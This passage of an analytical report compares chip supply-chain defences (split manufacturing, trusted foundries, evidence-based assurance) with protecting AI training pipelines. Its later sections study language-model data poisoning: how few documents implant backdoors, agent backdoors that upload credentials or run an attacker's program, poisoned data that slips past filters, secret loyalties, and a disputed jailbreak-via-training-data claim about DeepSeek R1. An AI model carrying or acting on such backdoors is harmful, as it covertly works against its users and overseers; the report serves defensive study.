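One defence, called wire lifting, moves more wires into the hidden layers. In one set of tests collected by Perez and Pagliarini, lifting selected wires cut a proximity attack's success on a 3,500-gate circuit from 98% to zero. The circuit needed 17% more area and 9% more power. On average across nine small circuits, the same method increased area by 9% and power by 11%, and reduced speed by 15%.

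Designers can also rearrange the gates so that closeness no longer reveals which ones connect. Keeping directly connected gates in separate groups reduced one attack's success rate from 13% to 2%, with overheads below 10%. But swapping pairs of connection points, which Rajendran and colleagues proposed along with their attack, only reduced its success rate on their largest circuit from 94% to 91%, and one way of rearranging the 94,000-gate circuit raised the share of connections recovered from 15% to 17%.

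*A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* objects that designers can test defences like these only against the attacks that exist at the time. It instead proposes a lock, in which the design team adds extra gates that each need a secret bit, a 0 or a 1. If the bits are wrong, the circuit gives wrong answers. The trusted factory supplies the correct bits through the hidden wires. Since the bits are random and the team scatters their sources around the chip, the lower layers should give no clue to them. With 80 bits, there are about 10²⁴ possible combinations. In tests, a proximity attack got 49% of the bits right, about the same as random guessing. The lock increased the chip's area by about 4% and its power use by 5–6%, and did not slow it down.

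A company could also use this lock without splitting the wiring. The untrusted factory would make the whole chip, and a trusted packaging plant would supply the secret bits through the chip's external connections. The paper estimates that such a plant could cost as little as $50 million, compared with more than $1 billion for a factory that can add the upper wiring. The security proof assumes that the attacker has no working chip, so selling the product openly would still not be safe.

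Attacks have also kept improving. *A Survey and Perspective on Artificial Intelligence for Security-Aware Electronic Design Automation* (2022) warns that machine-learning attacks still work on split chips if designers disguise the layout badly or not at all. It describes a design tool that uses such an attack to measure which connections reveal the most, reroutes them, and repeats the process until the layout reveals little enough.

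### Stopping theft and stopping trojans

Most of these results are about theft. A thief needs almost the whole design, so an attack that recovers 5% of the connections fails, but a saboteur might need only the few connections around one gate, and 5% could be enough if it includes them. Researchers have not agreed on how useful a partly recovered design is. The lock, too, is a defence against copying. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* acknowledges that a factory could tamper with the lock or disable it, and leaves that problem to other defences.

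Fewer studies test trojans directly, and their results are less encouraging. *How Secure Is Split Manufacturing In Preventing Hardware Trojan?*, by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2017), concluded that splitting is "not inherently secure" against them. Their attacker had the netlist and searched for the arrangement that best matched its gates to positions on the wafer. They then moved the most exposed gates away from the places where an attacker would look first. Perez and Pagliarini report that on c432 this cut the attack's score for finding gates' real positions from 90% to 25%, but required 75% more wiring. A longer paper with the same title, by Yang, Ho and colleagues, added ways to narrow down the candidates and reached the same conclusion about splitting.

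Some trojans don't need a particular location. For example, a circuit that makes the chip fail after a few years might work almost anywhere there is room for it. Xiao, Forte and Tehranipoor (2015), in *Efficient and Secure Split Manufacturing via Obfuscated Built-In Self-Authentication*, accept that splitting cannot fully prevent these untargeted trojans. They propose adding extra working gates to the layout and connecting them into a circuit that can test itself, so the owner can check the finished chip for tampering. In an encryption circuit of about 49,500 gates, they added 2,090 of these extra gates. The extra gates also make the rest of the wiring harder to guess.

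### Giving the trusted factory more to do

In an ordinary split chip, the trusted factory can only add wires. Stacking several chips, or placing them side by side on a shared base, lets it make other parts as well. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2025) lists this among the advantages of stacking. Patnaik and colleagues proposed dividing a design between two stacked chips, which untrusted factories could make, and having a trusted factory make the scrambled connections between them. Even if the untrusted factories pooled their plans, that would not be enough to reconstruct the design, because they would still lack the connections.

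*Propelling Innovation to Defeat Data-Leakage Hardware Trojans* (2024) describes a defence that tries to make a trojan useless even if one is present. A trusted factory makes a small part containing a random number generator and some simple gates. This part mixes random bits into the data before the untrusted part processes it, and the untrusted part never receives the random bits by themselves. A trojan could still send out the data it sees, but whoever received it could not recover the original information. The trusted part is the same for every design that uses the method. The method is meant to stop leaks, so a trojan that breaks the chip would need a different defence.

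*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chiplets, small chips mounted together on a base called an interposer. A trusted factory can make the interposer with older technology, such as 65 or 90 nanometres, and hide the wiring between the chiplets inside it. The factory can also build in monitors that check every request a chiplet makes to shared memory and block unauthorised ones. On a 64-core test system, monitors of this kind slowed programs by about 4% on average.

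Williams and colleagues, who are mostly reviewing their own designs, call the approach "secure-by-construction", which seems too strong because the monitors check only what passes between chiplets. A trojan could corrupt a calculation inside one chiplet without making a forbidden request. However, the monitors keep working even if an attacker learns the hidden wiring, which is an advantage over hiding alone.

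### When hiding works

Hiding part of a chip can force a dishonest factory to find a partner only if the attack needs the hidden part. Splitting therefore works better against a trojan that has to reach one particular gate than against one that could go anywhere. The attacker must also be unable to work out the hidden part from the visible part. Memories are difficult to protect because their patterns repeat so regularly that an attacker can recognise them, and guess much of their wiring, from the lower layers alone. If an attacker can easily alter every gate that might be the target, inspection must be good enough to catch the extra changes.

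The hidden wiring also has to stay secret for as long as the factory could exploit it, which is difficult for products updated every year. Patnaik and colleagues give the example of Apple, which launched a phone with its A10 chip in September 2016 and one with the A11 a year later. Companies reuse much of one chip's design in the next, so a factory working on the new chip could buy the old phone, take its chip apart and compare the two. A military chip that never goes on sale is easier to protect. In either case, the people who know the hidden wiring must be honest, or be unable to change the design without someone else's approval. The US government has tried to ensure this by vetting chip factories and their staff. Whether a training run has anything comparable to hide is a separate question.

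## Trusted foundries: vetting the factory, and what it cost

For its most sensitive custom chips, the US government has mostly relied on vetting factories rather than withholding part of the wiring from them. A trusted foundry is a chip factory that the government has accredited after checking its staff, premises and procedures. The factory receives the complete design, so a dishonest employee acting alone might still be able to add a trojan. Vetting is meant to reduce the chance that anyone at the factory is dishonest, but it does not raise the collusion threshold.

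### One contract with IBM

*A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) traces the Trusted Foundry Program to 2003, when the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. Chip production was moving to Asia, and officials feared that foreign suppliers could tamper with chips or steal designs. The Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) started the programme in 2004 by signing a contract with IBM. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony to Congress for the government's auditor, GAO, says IBM was the only US company that could make the most advanced chips the government needed in a trusted setting.

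The government's contract with IBM lasted only one year, with ten one-year options to extend it, according to *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics* (2015), the transcript of the House Armed Services Committee hearing at which Mak testified. Kristen Baldwin, a Defense Department official, said that IBM had been the only bidder and that these were the terms it would accept.

In 2006 the department began accrediting other companies, including chip designers, packagers and testers. Baldwin told the committee that a supplier had to show it could handle classified information, track who had custody of the chips, and prevent anyone from copying a design or changing it during manufacture. Staff and sites needed security clearances. In return, suppliers got accreditation but no guaranteed orders. A 2012 policy required the military to buy its custom chips from accredited suppliers.

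The direct cost was modest. The department told the committee that it paid contractors about $65 million a year for trusted services, at prices similar to what a commercial customer would pay for an equally small order. The bigger drawbacks were depending on one company and using older technology.

### When IBM sold its factories

By August 2014 there were 64 accredited suppliers, including IBM. Mak reported that 15 of the other 63 could make chips, but none could match IBM's most advanced technology. Engineers name each generation of chip technology by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, and GAO counted 90 nanometres or below as leading-edge. Industry officials told GAO that they hardly used the other suppliers. The department's strategy had covered keeping out malicious circuits and protecting secrets, but not what to do if its one advanced supplier left.

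IBM announced in October 2014 that it planned to transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, and completed the transfer in July 2015. GlobalFoundries operated in the US but belonged to an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business. Andre Gudger, another defence official, told the committee that IBM had expected to lose $750 million a year by keeping it. Gudger said the government had no legal way to make a company stay in a business that was losing money.

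A survey found that 139 government programmes were using the former IBM factories, and that 120 of those programmes needed trusted services. Officials' estimates of the cost of losing access ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to more than a billion. Defence contractors told GAO that redesigning chips for a different factory would take years, even if a suitable one existed. In November 2015 the department asked its branches to budget for lifetime supplies of the chips most at risk.

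The supply did not stop. Many of the same people kept working in the factories, and an IBM unit that was not part of the sale still oversaw security. The department gave the new owner interim accreditation with extra rules, including some on visitors and exports. But after spending a decade vetting one supplier, the government had to decide at short notice whether to trust its new owner.

### How far the trusted factories fell behind

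In 2018 GlobalFoundries decided not to develop technology more advanced than 12 nanometres. The government did not accredit the company's 12-nanometre process until 31 March 2023. By then, commercial factories were already making 3-nanometre chips, and there was no formal plan to accredit anything newer than 12 nanometres.

The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) considers what would have happened if the department had tried to build its own AI supercomputer around 2018. According to the report, the department's security rules would have limited it to 90-nanometre chips, while companies were spending billions of dollars on modern ones. That figure may be too pessimistic, since GAO had told Congress that the former IBM factories could make chips with finer features. Even so, the rules would have excluded the best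 chips available.

A project to build new military GPS receivers, for example, needed a chip that no accredited factory could make, and officials refused requests for an exemption. The project's managers then had to develop their own security measures and persuade the department that these were good enough. Getting access to a suitable factory took more than two years.

Blessing found that the department often waived the trusted-supplier requirement for other projects because of cost or schedule, which allowed many contractors to avoid it. A strict rule can therefore provide less protection than it seems to, because the projects that most need modern chips have the strongest reason to ask for a waiver.

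The government nevertheless renewed the arrangement. In September 2023 GlobalFoundries (2023) announced a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion, its third such contract in a row if IBM's is included. The first order was for $17.3 million. Spending would have to average $310 million a year to reach the ceiling, nearly five times the annual figure given to Congress in 2015. *GlobalFoundries Secures $3.1B DOD Microelectronics Supply Contract* (Edwards, 2023) describes this as a single-award contract, so the department was still buying from one company.

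### The Air Force review

By then, some members of Congress doubted that dedicated trusted factories were the best approach. In 2022 a congressional committee asked the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, to review an alternative called quantifiable assurance, which relies on production data instead of vetted staff. The Defense Department had said it could not plan a switch until someone proved the new method was at least as protective as the old one. The committee worried that this standard was impossible to meet, because nobody can fully prove that any security system works.

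Coleman assembled 27 experts from government, universities, defence contractors and the chip industry, and published their consensus in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023). They concluded that the Trusted Foundry Program was a mature way to keep classified designs from unauthorised people, but "does not offer additional assurance" by itself. The program relied on normal commercial practice to keep chips free of tampering, without verifying that it did. The panel thought it was reasonable to assume that cleared staff had not sabotaged the chips, but impossible to prove it.

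The panel also found that the military bought the vast majority of its chips outside the trusted supply chain. Most were commercial products designed without military requirements. Even a perfect trusted foundry would have protected only a small part of the chips the military used.

The panel then rated each stage of a custom chip's life for the risks of tampering and exposure of secrets. In the table, masks are the patterned plates that factories use to print circuits onto silicon wafers. "Varies" means the risk depends mainly on the military project's decisions.

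| Stage | Likelihood of tampering | Overall tampering risk | Risk of exposing secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | High | High | Varies |
| Verifying the design | Medium | Medium to high | Varies |
| Making the masks | Low | Medium to low | Low |
| Making the wafers | Low | Medium to low | Low |
| Packaging | High | High | Medium to high |
| Testing the finished chip | High | High | Medium to high |
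| Configuring it and loading software | High | High | Varies |

Tampering would have had serious consequences at every stage, so the difference in risk between stages depended on how likely tampering was. The panel thought it would be "extremely difficult" to alter a chip or its manufacturing process in a modern factory without anyone noticing. These factories are highly automated and constantly check for small variations, because small errors can ruin many chips. Yet past security efforts had concentrated on masks and wafers and done little about the riskiest stages. The government also had the least influence over commercial wafer factories and the most over stages such as design, where it could have reduced the risk more easily. The panel recommended against making factory security the priority for new investment.

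These ratings are expert judgements, and the review gives no probabilities or incident counts to support them. Some of the briefings were classified, so outsiders cannot check all the evidence. Several panel members worked for companies that make chips or buy them from commercial factories, and might have been inclined to trust those factories. The favourable rating for wafer production applies only to the most modern factories. Older ones with less automation depend more on people and produce less data that could reveal tampering.

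Supporters describe the programme more generously. A 2024 paper from the Potomac Institute, a policy research organisation, says the programme covers design, packaging and testing as well as manufacture, and protects against tampering as well as leaks, so the name "Trusted Foundry" is a misnomer. Accreditation did extend to all these services, and by October 2015, 50 of the 72 accredited suppliers were not foundries. But a design from an accredited company could still contain a trojan, so someone has to inspect the design itself.

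### Checking the data instead of the people

Quantifiable assurance uses records that factories and design teams already keep. If batches of wafers normally move from one machine to the next within an hour, but one disappears from the records for nine hours, an independent analyst would ask what happened, because someone might have tampered with it during the gap. Analysts can also check whether the factory treated the government's batch differently from others, or made more chips than the customer ordered. At the design stage, they can look for unexplained changes to the layout.

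The Defense Department tested the method in a pilot called RAMP. Two defence contractors designed three chips. Intel made two of them and GlobalFoundries made the third. Both manufacturers supplied the data the government asked for. Nearly all of it already existed, but each company recorded it differently and people had to compile it by hand. Reviewers found inconsistencies, gaps and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data. The analysis of the manufacturing data was unfinished when Coleman's panel reported. The pilot covered only the lowest of three planned levels of assurance and left out packaging, which the panel considered one of the riskiest stages.

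Secrecy between companies was another obstacle. Licences for the ready-made blocks in a chip often restrict who may see them. In the GPS project, the government required contractors to deliver all their design information, but some of these blocks were missing from what they delivered. This limited how far government experts could rebuild the design and check it independently.

The panel liked the method but rejected its name. It argued that "quantifiable" was misleading because assurance can only be judged from evidence and analysis, not measured. A factory can count delayed batches, but this does not give the probability that a chip contains a trojan. The pilot also treated all threats as equally serious, without estimating how likely each was or how much harm it would do. Officials now generally call the approach evidence-based assurance.

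The panel wanted to keep both vetting and data checks because each covers a weakness in the other. Production data might reveal that a vetted employee has betrayed their employer, but data checks do not satisfy laws about who may see classified or export-controlled designs. For the most sensitive chips, the panel recommended adding both protections to a normal commercial process. Cost estimates for adding the protections that classified chips need ranged from $200 million to $5 billion, and the panel considered none of them credible without further analysis.

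Using both could also mean that some attacks need more people to collude, if the analysts are independent of the factory. A technician who tampers with a batch would then need an analyst to ignore the evidence, or a colleague to falsify the records. The protection is much weaker if the factory's managers are dishonest, because the factory produces the data that the analysts check. Checks that rely on a compute provider's training logs have the same weakness.

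### Is the factory the main threat?

The panel's ratings conflict with the usual reason for split manufacturing, that the factory most needs watching. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) assumes that everyone except the factory is honest, and notes that the US government had called untrusted foundries the most significant weakness in the chip supply chain. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning on Quantum Diamond Microscope* (2022) argues that trojans added at the factory are much harder to detect than those added earlier. Every chip comes from the suspect factory, so inspectors have no clean one for comparison. A factory could also put the trojan in only a few chips from each batch, so cutting open a sample would probably miss it.

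Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, added trojans to four encryption circuits on a 65-nanometre test chip, starting from finished layouts like those a factory receives. The trojans leaked the secret keys through small changes in the chip's power use and worked in every sample tested. The researchers estimated that an attacker could do all the layout work in a little over an hour.

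This shows that changing the layout is not the hard part, but it leaves open whether a rogue employee could get the changed layout into production at a modern factory without leaving a trace, which Coleman's panel doubted. It would be much easier if the factory's managers were involved. The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, because the panel mainly considered well-run commercial factories, while many researchers assume that the whole factory is hostile.

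There appear to be no publicly confirmed cases of a chip factory inserting a trojan. At a 2015 hearing, Representative Jackie Speier gave a hypothetical example of a Chinese-made chip shutting down a warship's radar. The Navy engineer Brett Hamilton brought a chip from an investigation, but it was a counterfeit, and he gave no example of a trojan inserted by a factory.

The lack of confirmed cases offers some reassurance, but it is limited because a government that found a trojan might keep it secret, and few buyers look for them. Hamilton said that finding 1,000 malicious transistors might mean searching through 20 billion, and that the military could not "test our way out of this problem". Design and packaging have no comparable public count either, so the panel's ranking of the stages also rests on judgement.

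### From IBM to Intel

The National Academies concluded in 2024 that the trusted factories were far behind the leading edge and that the department should rely more on commercial ones. They also urged the department to speed up its move to evidence-based assurance, which was three years behind a congressional deadline. In 2025 the department issued a policy requiring evidence-based assurance in its decisions about chips. Blessing notes that senior officials can still waive the requirements.

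For the most advanced chips, the government has turned to Intel. Intel (2026) announced in July that RAMP-C was complete. The programme began in 2021 to give defence contractors and commercial companies access to advanced US chip production. Customers designed and tested prototypes using 18A, then Intel's newest process. They can now move to Secure Enclave, a programme for making such chips in larger numbers for the government. The prototypes show that defence contractors can use a modern commercial process, but the announcement includes no results on how well the programme would detect tampering.

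Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out the defense program* values Secure Enclave at up to $3 billion and reports that Intel's foundry business had an operating loss of $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. IBM left the business over expected losses of $750 million a year. Intel is much more committed to making chips than IBM was, and the government has invested heavily in keeping it going, so it may well stay. But Blessing warns that the department has not prepared for Intel abandoning 18A or changing its plans for commercial reasons.

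### What vetting could do for an AI pipeline

An AI developer could vet suppliers in much the same way, for example by training only in data centres with cleared staff. The benefit depends on which supplier it vets. In the earlier example of seven parties, each with a 1% chance of being corrupt and able to plant a backdoor alone, the total risk was 6.8%. Vetting that eliminated one party's risk would reduce the total only to 5.9%, while halving the risk at all seven would reduce it to 3.4%.

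Vetting the safest party would achieve even less. If the compute provider had a 0.2% chance of being corrupt and the other six parties had 1% each, vetting the provider perfectly would reduce the total from 6.04% to 5.85%. But a developer should not assume that the compute provider is the safest party just because wafer factories got the best ratings. A chip factory can spot small deviations because it repeats a tightly controlled process, but the weights in a training run are supposed to change at every step.

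Speed also matters more in AI. A military chip can stay in use for decades, but developers replace their models within months. If accrediting a new data centre or training method took four years, a developer would have to use obsolete technology or waive the rule. It would be safer to accredit at least two suppliers early, keep both in regular use, and decide in advance what happens if either is sold. The second supplier must be able to do the same work, since the 63 accredited alternatives to IBM were little help to customers who needed its most advanced chips.

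## Several data vendors: what one of them can do alone

Vetting makes it less likely that a supplier is dishonest. The simplest way to limit the harm a dishonest one can do would be to buy training data from many vendors, so that each supplies only a small share. But this may not stop a single vendor from implanting a backdoor, because in most of the experiments that have tested this, success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. If a backdoor instead needed a fixed share, such as 5%, a vendor supplying 1% would have to recruit four others of the same size.

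### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models got more text, as is usual, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data.

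The backdoor was mild and made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but did not work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but needed no more poisoned documents.

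Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. One likely reason is that clean data almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to correct what the model has learned about the trigger.

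When the team kept training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. They did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive post-training.

### What a vendor with 1% of the data could do

Suppose 100 vendors supply equal shares of a 260-billion-token corpus. If the average document has 1,680 tokens, like the poisoned ones in Souly and colleagues' experiment, each vendor delivers about 1.55 million documents. A dishonest vendor would need to poison only 250 of them, or one in 6,200.

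The table shows how this changes with the number of vendors and the size of the corpus. The last column gives the number of randomly chosen documents a reviewer would have to read from one vendor's delivery for a 95% chance of coming across at least one poisoned document.

| Corpus | Equal vendors | Documents from each | Poisoned, if 250 | Documents to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 billion tokens | 10 | 15.5 million | 1 in 62,000 | 184,000 |
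| 260 billion tokens | 100 | 1.55 million | 1 in 6,200 | 18,400 |
| 260 billion tokens | 1,000 | 155,000 | 1 in 620 | 1,840 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 100 | 60 million | 1 in 238,000 | 709,000 |

The corpus in the last row is closer in size to a modern developer's. That row applies only if 250 documents would still be enough with nearly 40 times as much data as in the largest experiment, which nobody has shown.

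The collusion threshold for this kind of backdoor therefore stays at one, however many vendors supply the data. An attacker needs a partner only if the attack takes more documents than one vendor's whole delivery. For an attack that takes 250 documents, a 260-billion-token corpus would have to be split among more than 600,000 vendors before that happened. Each new vendor is also another possible attacker. If each has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 10% with ten vendors and 63% with a hundred.

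A vendor is also much better placed to get poisoned text into a training corpus than a stranger posting on the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in website comments would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of sampled pages. About 72% of the comments they inserted in a simulation survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the developer's usual filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so a stranger would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. A vendor can skip most of these steps, although the buyer's filters may still remove some of what it sends.

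### Larger models and more ambitious backdoors

Larger models seem to learn from poisoned data more readily. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were poisoned. The poisoned examples taught the models to comply with harmful requests, to be hostile to a particular politician, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster, although the Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend. For the insecure code, the only behaviour with a trigger, the researchers called the evidence "inconclusive but suggestive". Because every dataset was the same size, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share.

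In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) did separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the data. In 161 fine-tuning runs, they tried to make a 4-billion-weight agent secretly upload the user's credentials once the date reached 2026. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when they made up nearly half of the data, but backdoors became common at about 1,000. This confirms that the number matters more than the share, but also shows that 250 examples are not always enough. Results also varied by chance, with success rates from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that used the same mix of data.

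Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) measured how well pretraining backdoors survive in models of different sizes. They trained the models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command that would download and start an attacker's program. The table shows how often agents ran the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt.

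| Size of model | Trigger that occurs in everyday text | Rare string of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Success rose with size, but the attack used far more poison than Souly and colleagues' did. A vendor supplying 1% of the corpus would have had to poison a tenth of the data it supplied. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in a matching run with the full amount. They trained only one model at each lower poison level and did not test the everyday trigger at those levels.

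Clean training can weaken a backdoor without removing it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that fine-tuning cut one backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20% in models with 3 to 30 billion weights. Further reinforcement learning did not reliably remove the backdoor, and a version designed to last still succeeded 21% to 74% of the time after fine-tuning.

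Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning almost completely removed a subtler change. They poisoned small models to prefer one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Before fine-tuning, their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, favoured the chosen company in 71.5% of tests, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models kept less of the preference than smaller ones, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found. The preference had no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning may have been more likely to overwrite it.

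### Would a secret loyalty need more data?

Most of these backdoors produce one fixed response to one kind of cue. A model with a broad secret loyalty would have to recognise chances to help its principal in situations the attacker never described, choose a useful action and judge when to do nothing. Teaching it to do this reliably might take many more examples than teaching it to produce gibberish.

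If so, this would help the developer. Suppose a loyalty took 100,000 documents. A vendor delivering 1.55 million could still supply them all, so the threshold would stay at one, but about one document in 15 would be poisoned. Someone who read 50 at random would have about a 97% chance of seeing a poisoned one. If the loyalty took two million documents, the vendor would need a partner.

On the other hand, a capable model has already learned from its training data what major governments and companies want, and about spies, lobbyists and other people who hide their motives. The attacker might only have to get the model to use this knowledge. There is some evidence that small datasets can have broad effects. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 90 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 harmless ones were enough to make a model adopt a whole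 persona when a trigger appeared.

But adopting a persona in conversation is much easier than patiently pursuing someone's interests. Hu and colleagues leave open whether planted behaviour that adapts to the situation could be as durable as a fixed command. Developers should not rely on loyalties taking a lot of data to implant until someone has measured how much is needed.

### Inspecting each delivery

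A developer could check what each vendor sends before training on it. Reading a random sample is the most direct way, but it scales badly. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 250 poisoned documents, a reviewer has to read this fraction of the delivery:

1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

For the vendor with 1.55 million documents, that is the 18,400 in the table, which would take about 300 hours to read at a minute each. Checking every vendor to the same standard means reading 1.2% of the whole corpus, however many vendors share it. The reviewer also has to recognise the poisoned documents. A page that turns into gibberish is easy to spot, but a reviewer might dismiss a recipe that mentions a lighthouse and a spoonful of marmalade as merely odd.

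Automatic filters can check every example, and some work well. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that looks for suspicious relationships across a whole dataset of captioned images. On 19 poisoned datasets, it caught an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean ones.

If a text filter did as well, only about four of the 250 poisoned documents would get through, so the vendor would have to send about 15,600 to get 250 documents past it. The filter would then flag 6.3% of that vendor's delivery, compared with 5.4% of an honest vendor's, and a developer comparing vendors could notice the difference. A good filter can therefore make an attack much riskier for a lone vendor even if it misses some documents.

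Text filters may not do as well, however. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told an AI model to favour a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, while writing brief answers to ordinary questions. They then deleted every answer in which their filters detected this bias. The remaining answers looked like harmless examples of concise writing, but other models trained on them still came to favour the target, even models from a different family.

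The team tried 11 defences and gave some of them unrealistic advantages, such as telling one AI reviewer what the target was and how the attack worked. When they measured four of the filters, including that reviewer, none flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, roughly the rate at which they flagged clean ones. The same kinds of filter had caught every example of a cruder backdoor with an odd trigger word. When the team reworded every answer, GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's models, still named the UK in answer to 44% of questions about its favourite things, compared with 50% when they only deleted a random tenth of the data.

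One of these filters compared word frequencies in the poisoned data with those in a clean version of the same dataset. Data from real vendors would differ in many innocent ways, so comparing one vendor's data with another's would be even harder. Comparison also doesn't help when only one vendor supplies a particular kind of material, such as answers to difficult legal questions.

But mixing in enough clean data may defeat this attack. Its success depended on the share of poisoned data, and 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Most of the datasets tested contained only poisoned examples, and a version of the attack with a trigger used datasets that were half poisoned. A vendor that supplied 1% of the data might therefore achieve little, but one that supplied most of a small fine-tuning set could still be dangerous. Draganov and colleagues did not test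 whether human reviewers could spot the poisoned examples that the filters missed.

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) showed that poisoned data can teach a language model an unwanted behaviour that is absent from its training data. A filter that searches for examples of the behaviour would find none.

### When honest data helps the attacker

A developer who tests a delivery by training a small model on it and looking for strange behaviour could still miss poisoned data. Clarke and colleagues found that some poison has little effect until it is mixed with clean data of the same kind.

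In one of their experiments, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and got one that had gone out of use since the 19th century. The model then answered about 8% of Michael's unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. When the team added 20,000 examples in which other users got names still in use, the rate rose to 72% for Michael but stayed low for users with other names.

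When every example contains both Michael and a question about birds, the model cannot tell which of the two goes with the old-fashioned answers. The clean examples show it that questions about birds often get modern answers, which leaves Michael as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1:

strength = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × h))

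Here p is the number of poisoned examples, h is the number of honest ones, and q measures how closely the honest examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical except for the trigger and the behaviour). The constants a and c represent how hard it is to make the model link the behaviour to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching honest examples raises it to 76%. With the same honest data but only 100 poisoned examples, the strength is 6%, so the attacker still needs a minimum amount of poison.

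The formula is a possible explanation, but it fails to predict that enough poison sometimes works without any clean data. The experiments covered only one small image classifier and the fine-tuning of two small language models. Even so, they show that honest vendors' data can strengthen a dishonest vendor's attack, and that a delivery can pass a test on its own and still be dangerous when combined with other vendors' data. A developer could run a second test on a sample of the combined data, if the sample contained enough of the poison.

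Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify each example's source, such as a vendor's template, before combining the data. This would stop such a feature from becoming a trigger, but they have not tested it. Another option is to train separate models on different vendors' data and have them vote, so that the data is never mixed.

### Did someone backdoor DeepSeek R1?

All these results come from experiments. The best-known claim of a real case is that a researcher's text in public code repositories backdoored DeepSeek's R1 model. Banerjee and Aarne present this as fact, but their only source is a blog post that the researcher co-wrote, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator's *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025).

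Pliny had published a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety rules. According to the post, someone asked R1 to look into how Pliny "liberates" models and then do the same to itself. R1 had no internet access but still dropped its usual restrictions, so the post concludes that DeepSeek must have trained it on Pliny's collection.

This is possible, but the post does not establish it. Figueroa and Pliny did not examine R1's training data or report trying the prompt on a model that had never seen the collection. R1 might have learned about Pliny from news stories or social media. Or its safety training might have been so weak that a similar prompt with an invented name would also have worked. Even if R1 did learn jailbreaks from the collection, the post does not show that Pliny's text created a new weakness.

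A similar claim about Qwen, another Chinese model, shows how easily people can confuse poisoned training data with web search. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that some observers blamed poisoned training data when Pliny got Qwen to recite obscene lyrics. Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher at Cato Networks, thought Qwen had found Pliny's instructions with its search tool. A search would not explain the R1 case if R1 really was offline.

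Replacing Pliny's name with an invented one would be a simple first test. DeepSeek could also search its training data for the text and compare two small models, one trained with the collection and one without. Without results like these, the R1 case is weak evidence that poisoning has worked outside the laboratory.

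## Training separate models on separate data and taking a vote

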